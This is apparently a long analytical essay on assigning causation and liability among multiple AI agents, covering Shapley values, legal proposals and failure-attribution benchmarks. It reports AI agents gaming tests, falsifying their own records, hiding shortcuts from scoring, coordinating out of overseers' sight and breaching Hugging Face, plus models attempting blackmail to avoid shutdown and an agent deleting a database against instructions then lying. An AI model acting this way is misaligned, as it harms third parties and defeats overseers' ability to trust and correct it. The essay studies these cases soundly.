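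Additivity matters when one incident causes several losses. Suppose A and B were each enough to crash one server, costing $60,000, and B and C were each enough to crash another, costing $30,000. A owes $30,000, B owes $45,000 and C owes $15,000, whether the owners sue together or separately. Without additivity, the parties would have a reason to fight over how to group the claims. A regulator that wants fines to rise steeply for repeated harm would have to give up additivity. Other sets of conditions also lead to the Shapley value. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) derives it for price-fixing firms from a list of requirements, some of them very modest, such as that the split shouldn't depend on the currency.

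A share can be negative even when all four conditions hold. Suppose that in the case of the doctor who prescribes a lethal drug and the nurse who carelessly fails to give it, the patient's deterioration costs $100,000 and death would have cost $1 million. The doctor's mistake would have cost $1 million alone but adds nothing once the nurse has been careless, so the doctor's share is the average, $500,000. The nurse's carelessness would have cost $100,000 alone but saves $900,000 given the doctor's mistake, so the nurse's share is minus $400,000. Lando and Schweizer consider it an advantage of the Shapley value that it can account for such offsetting benefits. But I doubt any court would order a payment to a nurse for forgetting a patient's medicine, and a penalty would need a floor at zero.

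### Orders that never happened

A's operator could object that the agents all started at once, so averaging over imaginary orders of joining does not help identify what caused the failure.

Ferey and Dehez accept that every v(S) is hypothetical except the one for the full group, which is the loss that actually occurred. But the but-for test also compares the actual loss with a hypothetical one. They think the test goes wrong by making only that comparison. In case 2, A adds nothing to the full group because B and C were already enough to cause the loss, and the operators of B and C can say the same about their own agents. It would be wrong to conclude that none of them contributed, because an agent that adds nothing to the full group can still add to a smaller one.

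This is a good answer to anyone who already accepts the but-for or NESS test, but it doesn't justify the weights. Whether B and C would have brought down the server without A is a factual question that someone could test on a copy of the server. No experiment could show that a pair should count for 1/6 and the full group for 1/3. Those numbers come from the four conditions, which are mostly about fairness, and Ferey and Dehez say fairness is their aim. So the Shapley value is better seen as a way to split a debt than as a measurement of causation.

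### Agents that respond to what they see

The agents in the server cases each act once, at the same time, but real agents usually act many times and adjust to what they observe. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) models several agents acting in rounds. Each sees only part of the situation and follows a policy, a rule that selects an action based on the agent's information. The paper turns this into a structural causal model by treating all randomness as external. An investigator can then replay a run with the same randomness but a different action.

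Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that a definition of causation should have two properties in this setting. One, which they call counterfactual eligibility, is that an action should be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined replay of events. They give the example of an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water and will do so unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. If he had held back the first time, he would have poisoned the water the second time, so saving the victim requires changing both decisions. The but-for test therefore makes the poisoning and the later inaction a joint cause of death. Counterfactual eligibility excludes the inaction, because the assassin held back only when he knew the water was already poisoned.

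In their other example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard picks the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the 2015 HP definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death, because if we hold fixed that the wine was poisoned, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. That seems wrong, since the assassin would have poisoned the other drink whichever one the bodyguard chose. The same reasoning would make a security agent a cause of a break-in because it protected one server while an attacker watched and chose another.

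Triantafyllou and colleagues rule this out with a property they call actual cause-witness minimality, which requires the cause and the frozen actions to be minimal when taken together. Poisoning the wine is already a cause by itself, so a larger combination that adds the bodyguard's choice doesn't qualify. Ranking worlds by how normal they are doesn't solve the problem, because in this example it leaves no causes at all. Their own definition, which has both properties, starts with a but-for cause and keeps only the actions that the agents took on unchanged information, treating the others as background conditions.

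To find out how much this matters, the researchers used a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each player has cards numbered from 1 to N and bids one each round for a prize of varying value. The team with the higher combined bid wins the prize. Two agents with simple fixed rules played against two partly random opponents. The researchers searched 250 games that the agents lost or drew, 50 for each N from 4 to 8, for the plays that had caused them not to win.

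With six cards each, the two agents made 12 plays per game. Judged by counterfactual eligibility, the 2015 HP definition wrongly counted two or more of those plays as parts of causes in at least half of the games, and the but-for test wrongly counted three or more. The HP definition also broke the minimality requirement for at least four causes in most games, and the typical game had 13 or more causes. The but-for test can't break that requirement because it doesn't freeze anything.

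Correcting these errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 percent, depending on the method of calculation. These figures sum the changes for both agents in the most affected games, so they are worst cases rather than typical results. Chockler and Halpern's measure was the most sensitive to violations of counterfactual eligibility but barely sensitive to other violations. Removing non-minimal causes changed its scores in only one of the 250 games.

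Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that an agent could lower its score under Chockler and Halpern's measure by being more determined to do harm. If the assassin would have poisoned the water only at the first chance, his degree of responsibility is 1. If he would also have tried again, it drops to 1/2, because saving the victim now requires changing two of his decisions. Programming an AI agent to resend a failed delete command would lower its score in the same way. The measure that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose instead doesn't reduce an agent's score when the extra decisions that must change are its own, so the assassin scores 1 either way.

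The replacement also averages over all the causes an agent took part in, instead of using only the one that gives the highest score. This answers the complaint by Baier and colleagues, but someone has to decide how much each cause counts. In one drawn game with five cards each, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other as the researchers took more details of the causes into account. They also assumed that they knew every agent's policy and all the relevant randomness, which an investigator of a real incident won't know.

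The protection against determined wrongdoers covers only what a single agent would have done. If a second assassin would have made the second attempt, the first assassin's score falls to 1/2 again even under the new method, and the second, who did nothing, scores 0. An operator could lower an agent's score in the same way by giving the retry to another agent.

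## What counts as one agent

The measure that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose treats a second attempt by the same assassin differently from an attempt by a second assassin. This distinction is easy to draw for people but often hard for software, because an operator can copy an agent, divide its job among several smaller ones, or pass its notes to a replacement. Someone has to list the separate actors before applying the but-for test, the NESS test, the HP definition or the Shapley value.

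### One outage at three levels

Suppose that A, B and C in case 1 are copies of one model, and that a single firm runs all three. The server fails at 100 requests a second, and each copy sends 100. If we remove one copy, the other two still bring the server down, so no copy is a but-for cause. If we remove the firm, all three copies go with it and the server stays up. Let X be 1 if the firm runs its agents and 0 if it doesn't. A, B and C then each equal X, so

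F = max(A, B, C) = X

and the firm is a but-for cause. That also makes it a cause under the NESS test and every version of the HP definition.

Both verdicts are right, because one is about a copy and the other is about the firm, but the choice between them affects the penalty. When the agents belonged to three unconnected firms, only the group counted as a cause under the 2015 HP definition, and the group had no money to pay a fine. Here the group has an owner that can be fined. Similarly, if one firm sent both delete commands in Case 4, it no longer matters which arrived first, because the data would have survived if the firm had sent neither.

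We can also look one level up, at the model's developer. Suppose three separate firms run the same model, and a fault in the model makes it retry failed requests too often. No firm is a but-for cause of the failure, since the other two would still have sent 200 requests a second. But the developer's mistake is a but-for cause, because without it each agent would have sent only 30 requests a second, keeping the total at 90, below 100.

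Counting at a higher level, such as the firm or the model, can hide useful distinctions. If one of a firm's thousand agents deletes a database, naming the firm may settle who pays, but it doesn't help anyone find the agent that needs fixing. Counting by model would reduce most of the market in Staufer and colleagues' survey to three actors, since nearly all the products surveyed rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

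### How copying and splitting change the shares

When three firms run one agent each, the Shapley value in case 1 assigns each firm 1/3 of the $90,000 loss. If A's firm adds a second copy of A that also sends 100 requests a second, the loss stays the same because the server would have failed anyway. But the four identical agents now have a share of 1/4 each, so A's firm owes 1/2, or $45,000, and the other two firms owe $22,500 each instead of $30,000.

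If A's firm instead splits its load between two agents that send 50 requests a second each, its share falls, even though the server still receives 300 requests a second. Each half adds the loss only when it joins second, immediately after the other half. That happens in two of the 24 possible orders, so each half has a share of 1/12. The two halves together owe 1/6, or $15,000, while B and C owe $37,500 each.

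Further splitting reduces the bill further. If A's firm divides its load equally among m agents, they bring the server down only in the orders where all of them join before B and C. The firm's total share is therefore

2 / [(m + 1)(m + 2)]

With ten agents the share is 1/66, or about $1,364. With 100 agents it is 1/5151, or about $17.

Splitting doesn't always pay, though, as the total shares of A's firm in the other server cases show.

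| Case | One agent sending 100 | Two agents sending 100 each | Two agents sending 50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Server fails at 100 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2. Server fails at 200 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3. Server fails at 300 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In case 3 both halves are necessary, so A's firm has two of the four necessary agents and pays half. An operator would gain from splitting only if it expected far more traffic than the server could handle. Operators can also gain from merging agents. If the operators of B and C combined their agents into one that sent 200 requests a second, their joint share in case 1 would drop from 2/3 to 1/2.

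None of this removes an operator from the list of causes. In case 1 the two halves are sufficient for the failure together but not separately, so both pass the NESS test. Under the degree of responsibility, the split even hurts the operator. Each half has a degree of 1/3, because B and C would both have to stop before the failure depended on that half. A regulator that fined each agent by its degree would therefore charge the firm $60,000 in total, twice what it would owe with one agent, whereas the same split halves the firm's bill under the other measure.

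A court could close the gap in case 1 by treating all of a firm's agents as a single participant, which brings the firm's share back to 1/3. The operator would then place each agent in a separate company or hide who runs it, and the court would have to find out who controls each agent.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues call tracing an AI's action to a person or company "thin identification", and compare it to the rules that make banks verify their customers. Their opening story shows how hard it could become. A homeowner lets an AI agent speed up the home's internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends cheap open-source agents to look at nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running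 the agent that approved the connection.

The story also leaves unclear whether the original agent and its copies are one actor or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues call this the problem of thick identity. Solving it means sorting AI systems into stable units that each pursue a coherent set of goals. They think the law needs such units because human liability works only when a human could have prevented the harm. If a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage, the law can punish the employee as well as the company, because the employee knows the plan and can choose not to carry it out. They want the law to have the same option for AI agents whose owners took reasonable care.

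One argument about misdirected penalties uses identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either one misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two people. But suppose each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's wrongs, or give Betty all her money before a court can seize it. The law has to treat these twins as one person and punish both.

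Arbel and colleagues argue that the boundaries of an agent should follow its goals, even when the code or the hardware suggests a different boundary. If two copies are working on the same task, stopping one may achieve nothing because the other will finish the job. But copies of one model that work for rival customers may have opposed goals. The causal tests instead identify the unit that performed the act, so a single copy can be the cause of a harm even when a penalty would have to influence a group of fifty.

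### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued. Identifiable humans would own it, and AI systems would run it. Every action on its behalf would need a digital certificate, which the owner would give to a managing AI. The manager could then pass limited permissions to other AIs.

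The certificate provides thin identity because it leads back to the owners. Thick identity is supposed to develop over time. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the managing AI has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly would waste their resources and eventually fail. The survivors would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and they would take precautions because paying damages would use up resources they need.

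This would help with the splitting problem. Two agents that each send 50 requests a second under one certificate would count as one participant, so A's firm would again owe 1/3 in case 1. But an owner could set up 100 A-corps with almost no assets, much as people already hide behind chains of subsidiaries. A court would know who owned them, but it would still need a rule for when to group them.

More seriously, the certificate controls only actions that need someone else's recognition. A bank or seller can refuse to deal with an AI that has no certificate, but a delete command works on an unprotected database whether or not the agent has one. The scheme would cover harms like those in the four cases only if servers rejected uncertified agents. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough and suggest imposing requirements on access to, for example, US markets and computing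 power. The argument from survival also relies on poorly run A-corps failing over time, and one agent could do serious damage before that happens.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, defend a looser version of the idea. They treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and assign as needed. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a judgment when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They imagine an AI that earns enough to pay its own server costs, outlives its owner and then harms someone. A court could seize its funds or shut down its software. Seizing assets can compensate a claimant even when, as with a ship, the thing held liable can't learn from it. Deterrence, however, requires an agent that changes its behaviour in response.

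### Whether penalties influence AI agents

Arbel and colleagues think AI agents will respond to penalties because they already respond to other disincentives. If one tool is slow or unavailable, an agent tries another. A fine or a lost permission would be another disincentive, and the agent wouldn't need to be conscious to take it into account, since even bacteria change course when the nutrients around them change. For sceptics, Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour as the legal payoffs shift.

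Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, is more doubtful, warning that the usual ways of controlling someone who acts on another's behalf (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Arbel and colleagues also cite two legal scholars with narrower objections. Maarten Herbosch thinks agents' current limits weaken the case for making them legal persons, and Lynn LoPucki wants to ban businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime.

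The simulation doesn't settle the matter, because a model that reads about a penalty in its instructions is unusually well placed to respond to it. Arbel and colleagues themselves say that a penalty works only if it affects the agent's goals and the agent learns of it while operating. Many agents finish a task in an hour and then cease to exist. A fine that arrives a year later can't change what such an agent did, though it might change how the operator sets up the next one.

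Other evidence suggests that agents do respond to threats, but not always by behaving better. Arbel and colleagues describe simulations in which some models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. They also mention a coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to leave it alone, then falsely claimed that nobody could recover the data. The prospect of a distant fine may have little effect on an agent that ignores explicit instructions.

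### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 provides more detailed evidence on counting and penalising agents. To test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. It had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Some of these agents started looking for ways to cheat, found a way to leave messages for one another, and eventually broke into Hugging Face.

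The fullest account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 later took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent ran on a single internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

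One agent set up the main message board on 8 July. The next morning, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes. Using the name PHASEONE[big] (METR replaced part of the name), this successor organised hundreds of agents to find ways of fooling the software that would score their tests. While active, it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board. METR found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

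On 10 July an agent called 38148c found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for other agents. Early the next day, it found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents then abandoned other projects to join in. Shivam points out in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that an agent didn't have to understand the whole attack, because it could pick up work that another had started. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories before the intrusion ended on 13 July.

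Within hours of finding the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tests without doing the tasks. METR reports that many expected the scoring software to read their records and disqualify them for this. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so submitting the answers would have worked. The expected penalty mostly led the agents to look for ways to hide the shortcut. At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied showed an interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7 percent succeeded in falsifying some entries, apparently only as small tests.

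Some agents weighed risks explicitly. One dropped a risky experiment on the scoring process after estimating that it had less than a 5 percent chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20 percent chance of spoiling the agent's own test. Others accepted such risks to benefit the group, especially when they had little budget left. One recruiter told an agent that the agent was already going to be disqualified and so had nothing to lose. This is close to the second story about Anna and Betty. The threat of a penalty does little to deter an agent that will sacrifice its own result to help the rest, and nothing to deter one that expects the penalty whatever it does.

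### Naming causes among the agents

Before applying any test, an investigator would have to establish who did what. METR at first doubted that each name on the message board belonged to one consistent agent, and mistook "PHASEONE" for a project stage. One agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, a homemade version of the A-corp certificate. METR eventually matched nearly all the messages to their senders, although it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents it considered often unreliable.

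The investigator also has to say which harm they are investigating. When an agent first showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack, and the share later passed 90 percent. Agents that joined later can't have caused the initial break-in, but some may have caused its spread. OpenAI describes one GPT-5.6 agent that repeated a known technique on a different server. That agent could be a but-for cause of the harm to that server even if the wider breach would have happened without it.

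Agent 38148c found and shared the credentials. To apply the but-for test to it, an investigator would need to know whether another agent would have found them instead. That seems quite possible, because the credentials were public and other agents were looking for credentials. OpenAI's agents had also found six exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, during unrelated work. Rerunning the events without 38148c would help test this, but OpenAI has deactivated the main model, and METR couldn't query it. Even if the model were available, the agents might behave differently on each run. The same doubt applies to the agent that founded the message board, because another board had already been in use for about five hours.

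Under the NESS test, the investigator would need to trace the credentials 38148c posted from the post to their use, and show that they were a necessary part of some set of events that actually led to the breach. The investigator wouldn't need to answer the question about replacements. METR says the agent found two working credentials, while OpenAI says it found 14. If several would have worked equally well, the people who exposed them are in a version of case 1, and none of those people is a but-for cause.

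The most prominent agent, PHASEONE[big], may not have been a cause of the breach. METR concluded that it was not a primary coordinator of the attack. PHASEONE[big] sent some agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test, but they found nothing, and it appears to have stopped looking. Those assignments resemble B's command in case 4, which had no effect on the loss. PHASEONE[big] could still be a cause if its earlier work brought together the agents that later broke in. To establish that, an investigator would have to find out why each of those agents joined.

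Under the HP definition, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that no other agent had posted working credentials by the time 38148c did. If that's true and the agents had no other way in, the breach depends on 38148c, which is therefore a cause even if a replacement was about to succeed. This is easier to prove than a but-for claim, because the records can show that nobody else had posted credentials but not what would have happened later. But the investigator would also need to know how the other agents would have responded to different messages, which the records alone can't show.

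### What changes at company level

Most of these difficulties disappear if we treat OpenAI as the actor, because it ran all the agents. The agents would not have attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's evaluation, so running the evaluation was a but-for cause of the breach, regardless of which agent found the credentials or how many joined in.

That version of the test removes the whole activity. A court that asks what would have happened with due care has to examine particular decisions. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same evaluation, in which agents were already using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, repaired it, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the breach, because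 the July agents were part of a new run and used a different flaw. Keeping the evaluations suspended until the agents could no longer reach the internet would have prevented it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The period examined also matters. OpenAI chose the dates for METR's investigation, which began on 26 June. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* cites the company as saying the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach. An investigation limited to the later dates can show which agents acted, but not whether a different decision in May would have prevented everything that followed.

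Counting companies and people instead of individual agents also changes the pattern of causation. The breach looks at least partly overdetermined among the agents, because many of them could have replaced one another, but the companies and people look more like jointly necessary causes. The agents needed OpenAI's evaluation, a flaw in another company's software, credentials that users had exposed, and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. If each was necessary, each passes the but-for test, and a court would have to use fault to distinguish OpenAI from Hugging Face, the victim.

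Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, say it is an open question whether the person responsible for an agent that directs a swarm should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. The incident shows that tying liability to the directing agent can be difficult, since the best-known organiser wasn't leading the attack and several other agents were. This doesn't affect who is liable when one company runs them all. Blycha and colleagues also report that California sued the OpenAI Foundation in November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Because such an allegation is about the company's precautions, the state would not need to prove which of the 700 agents caused the breach.

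OpenAI's restrictions applied to models and systems, not to individual agents. It had little choice, since many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack that METR identified, had stopped running by early on 12 July. OpenAI shut down the research model, locked away its weights (the numbers that define the model), and stopped work on models derived from it. Restricting only that model would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems.

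## Finding the causes in agents' logs

Before anyone can penalise an agent, someone has to establish what it did, which a log can show, and what would have happened if it had acted differently, which requires a rerun or a trustworthy set of equations. Engineers have a similar problem when a team of agents gets a task wrong and they want to know which agent to fix. They call this failure attribution, and they often automate it by giving a language model the log and asking it to name the agent and step at fault.

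### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that much of this research uses. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 teams of language-model agents that take turns to act. Software assembled 126 of the teams, and people designed the other, a five-agent system called Magentic-One. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total looking for the decisive error in each log, meaning a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If a log contains several such mistakes, the benchmark counts only the earliest.

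*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the logs. A user wants to know how much someone could earn by collecting bottles, based on information from Wikipedia. One agent fails to find the price of a bottle, and a second agent, which is meant to check the work, then uses an assumed price. The decisive error is the assumed price, presumably because the team could still have recovered from the failed search.

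Zhang and colleagues mainly tested GPT-4o. It identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent, using the best prompting method for each. Picking steps at random would have averaged about 12 percent. On the longest logs, which run to 130 steps, accuracy fell almost to zero.

Later methods do much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that traces how errors spread from step to step before identifying the step that caused the failure. It finds the right step in 50 percent of the logs from software-built teams and 33 percent of those from Magentic-One. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a language model's internal activity as it reads the log, and reports beating the best method it was compared with by about 6 percentage points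 on the first group and 9 on the second. It is unclear which of the two methods is better. Liao and colleagues' method did worse with three newer open-weight models than with GPT-4o, but they didn't try the strongest models now available.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that a simple program looking for error messages, repetition and drift from the task picked the right step in 17.2 percent of this benchmark's Magentic-One logs, the same rate as a GPT-4o judge. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a GPT-4o judge named the right agent in 59.8 percent of those logs but the right step in only 6.9 percent. Such a judge might identify the right operator to fine, but it couldn't reliably identify what the operator's agent had done wrong.

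### A but-for test under another name

Changing one step and checking whether the failure disappears is the but-for test, so it doesn't work when the harm is overdetermined. Suppose one agent on a team misreads a figure and another independently uses the wrong formula, and either mistake is enough to give a wrong answer. Correcting only one still leaves the answer wrong, so neither mistake counts as decisive under this test.

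That assumes the agents carry on after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write instead that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means the second mistake is repaired too, so the first is decisive only because it came first. Liao and colleagues let the rest of the run unfold, and Jin and colleagues define the error by rerunning it, so the original problem returns under both definitions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable.

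The table applies these definitions to the server and database cases, assuming that the agents act in alphabetical order and that each could have refrained from acting.

| Case | Later steps rerun | Later steps repaired | Failure becomes inevitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Server fails at 100 | No agent | A | A |
| 2. Server fails at 200 | No agent | A | B |
| 3. Server fails at 300 | A | A | C |
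| 4. Two delete commands | No agent | A | A |

In case 3 every agent was necessary, but each definition identifies only one. That is enough for an engineer, because fixing any one of the agents would prevent the same failure next time, but it is a poor basis for charging one operator $90,000 and the other two nothing.

When no single correction would prevent a failure, Wang, Wang and colleagues (*DCFA*, 2026) choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. This helps when a harm comes in degrees. In cases 1 and 2, however, correcting any one agent's conduct would not reduce the loss at all, so the three agents tie under this rule.

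*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) cites Halpern and Pearl's 2005 paper as an inspiration but doesn't use its main idea, which is to hold other facts at chosen values while testing a cause. For each step of a failed run, the method asks a language model for three small corrections and works out what would have followed from each. The step scores 1 if any correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. Two independent fatal errors therefore both score 0, because correcting one leaves the other in place. A harmless step can score 1 if a better version of it would have rescued the task.

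Bonagiri and colleagues found a successful correction for 555 of 1,299 failed runs. Some of the others may have had several independent causes, but a score of 0 doesn't distinguish those from runs where the three suggestions weren't good enough. The method is also for agents that work alone, so it doesn't yet show how to compare agents from different firms.

### Rerunning a step many times

A language model may act differently each time it faces the same situation, so a single rerun proves little. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a method that accounts for this variation. In one example, a customer-support agent receives a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The method should identify the decision as the cause, because the refund command only carried it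 out.

For each step in the log, the software does the following:

1. It restores the situation in which the agent acted, including its instructions and message history.
2. It lets the same model decide again, which Shah calls resampling the step.
3. It lets the run continue to the end and checks whether the outcome is bad.
4. It repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with what actually happened, giving a margin of error.

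Resampling an early step also resamples every step after it, so an irrelevant first step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step that still has a clear effect, the last point at which a different decision might have prevented the failure.

This comparison counts part of the effect twice when a failure needs two mistakes. Shah tested it on a small artificial model with three steps, in which the outcome is bad only if two specific steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each of these steps goes wrong 30 percent of the time. Resampling the earlier step also resamples the later one, so the chance of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only the later step leaves the first mistake in place and lowers the chance to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, but resampling everything lowers the risk by only 0.91.

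Shah corrects this with Shapley values, estimated at 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about zero for the remaining step. The exact value for each mistake, averaged over both orders, is

½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

so the estimates were close. But this is a test of joint necessity. Shah doesn't report one for overdetermination, though the same arithmetic shows what to expect if either mistake is enough by itself. Resampling both steps leaves a 51 percent chance of a bad outcome, so the earlier step has an effect of 0.49. Resampling the later step has no effect, because the first mistake already guarantees the failure. The single-step comparison would blame only the earlier mistake. The Shapley value would give each mistake 0.245, which treats them equally, but a court would have to scale the shares up to cover the whole loss.

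A more serious problem is that resampling compares what an agent did with what the same agent usually does. If an agent would delete the database every time it faced the same situation, resampling its decision changes nothing, so the decision has no measured effect. An agent that always deletes the database therefore gets no blame, while one that deletes it once in a hundred runs gets nearly all of it. Shah's software can also force a different action, which would avoid this result, but choosing that action is as hard as defining due care for an agent.

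Shah validated the method only on artificial models with known answers. This is a sensible start, since nobody knows the right answer for most real failures, but it doesn't show how well the method works on real agents.

### When experts disagree about the cause

The people who write the benchmark's answers don't always agree, and sometimes there may be no single right answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three experts to annotate 289 logs independently, without telling them what a good strategy would look like. In up to about 60 percent of cases, the experts disagreed about which steps caused the failure. For example, one analyst may expect the agents to search the web first and treat an attempt to solve the problem with code as the mistake, while another finds either approach acceptable.

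These experts could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about the cause, because the but-for test requires them to choose a correct action to replace the actual one. In and colleagues rank each step by the proportion of experts who marked it. The ranking is useful for deciding where to look first, but it measures agreement among the experts. A regulator shouldn't treat that proportion as the step's share of responsibility, because all three experts might mark a step that was only one of several sufficient causes.

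In and colleagues also found that language models, when sampled several times, produce a range of answers close to the experts'. They conclude that results on Who&When are poor mostly because the benchmark accepts only one answer. They may well be right about debugging, where an engineer can investigate three possible causes. But a list of plausible causes isn't enough for a regulator to justify fining a particular operator.

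### Imagined and executed reruns

Many of these methods define a cause by what a rerun would show but don't include a rerun. Xia and colleagues use judges that read the log and estimate what a correction would have done, as do Liao and colleagues. Bonagiri and colleagues run the corrected version for one of their four sets of tasks and have a model predict the outcome for the other three.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue for a stricter standard for claiming that something in an agent's history made it fail. Anyone making that claim should restore a saved state from the middle of the run, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. A judge who reads a finished log can't tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. In one collection of attacks on agents, for example,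 84.6 percent of the test tasks delivered harmful content through a response from a service. The content also arrived that way in 84.9 percent of the successful attacks they could classify, so that figure isn't evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses.

A real rerun can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a test environment and restored copies of them, using a fixed script in place of a language model. The copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed at random 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states did not include the position of the random number generator that decided which tool calls failed. When the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

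An investigator who compared the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. Still, the final grade was the same in every condition, so it is unclear how often such differences would change a verdict.

Executing the reruns has so far improved accuracy only modestly. When Chen and colleagues had a method check its suspects by rerunning the system, its step accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, uses reruns to create its answers. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, its 12,326 labels come from replaying the start of a run and inserting one error. Each failure therefore has a known cause, but a method can score well without handling two independent errors. In *RecordRoute* (2026), always naming the last step scored 49.4 percent on cases from that benchmark.

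### What investigators can't see or repeat

Real agents are harder to rerun than a fixed script. Shah notes that hosted models can give different outputs for the same input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because of rounding errors and the way providers process requests in batches. A model running by itself on a local machine can repeat a run exactly, but operators of agents built on GPT, Claude or Gemini usually share the provider's servers with other customers. Rerunning such an agent many times without a given act can at best show how likely the harm would have been.

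Runs are harder to repeat when the tools have real effects. Shah uses imitation tools and does not cover real ones that change the world. To rerun case 4, an investigator would need a copy of the database from just before the commands arrived. An owner with such a copy could have restored the data and avoided most of the loss.

Missing records may matter even more. The logs in Who&When contain what the agents produced but not the instructions and messages they received. Chen and colleagues judge that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21 percent of the benchmark's cases. On their own set of 220 failures, removing the inputs and the description of the system cut step accuracy from 30 to 17 percent and agent accuracy from 66 to 54 percent. Similar gaps are likely when agents belong to different firms, because A's operator knows what A received but may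 see only the messages B sent back.

METR had better access to the agents in the Hugging Face incident because one company ran them all. But METR still relied on error-prone AI agents to read much of the evidence, so its totals are probably more dependable than its judgments about individual agents. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Magentic-One logs, where GPT-4o often misjudged single failures but correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors overall.

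Totals are more dependable only if the reader's mistakes don't lean in one direction. Xia and colleagues found that automated judges tend to blame agents that check or retrieve information late in a run, when earlier mistakes first become visible. If METR's AI readers did the same, they would exaggerate the role of agents active when the attack became obvious, and counting more agents wouldn't correct that bias.

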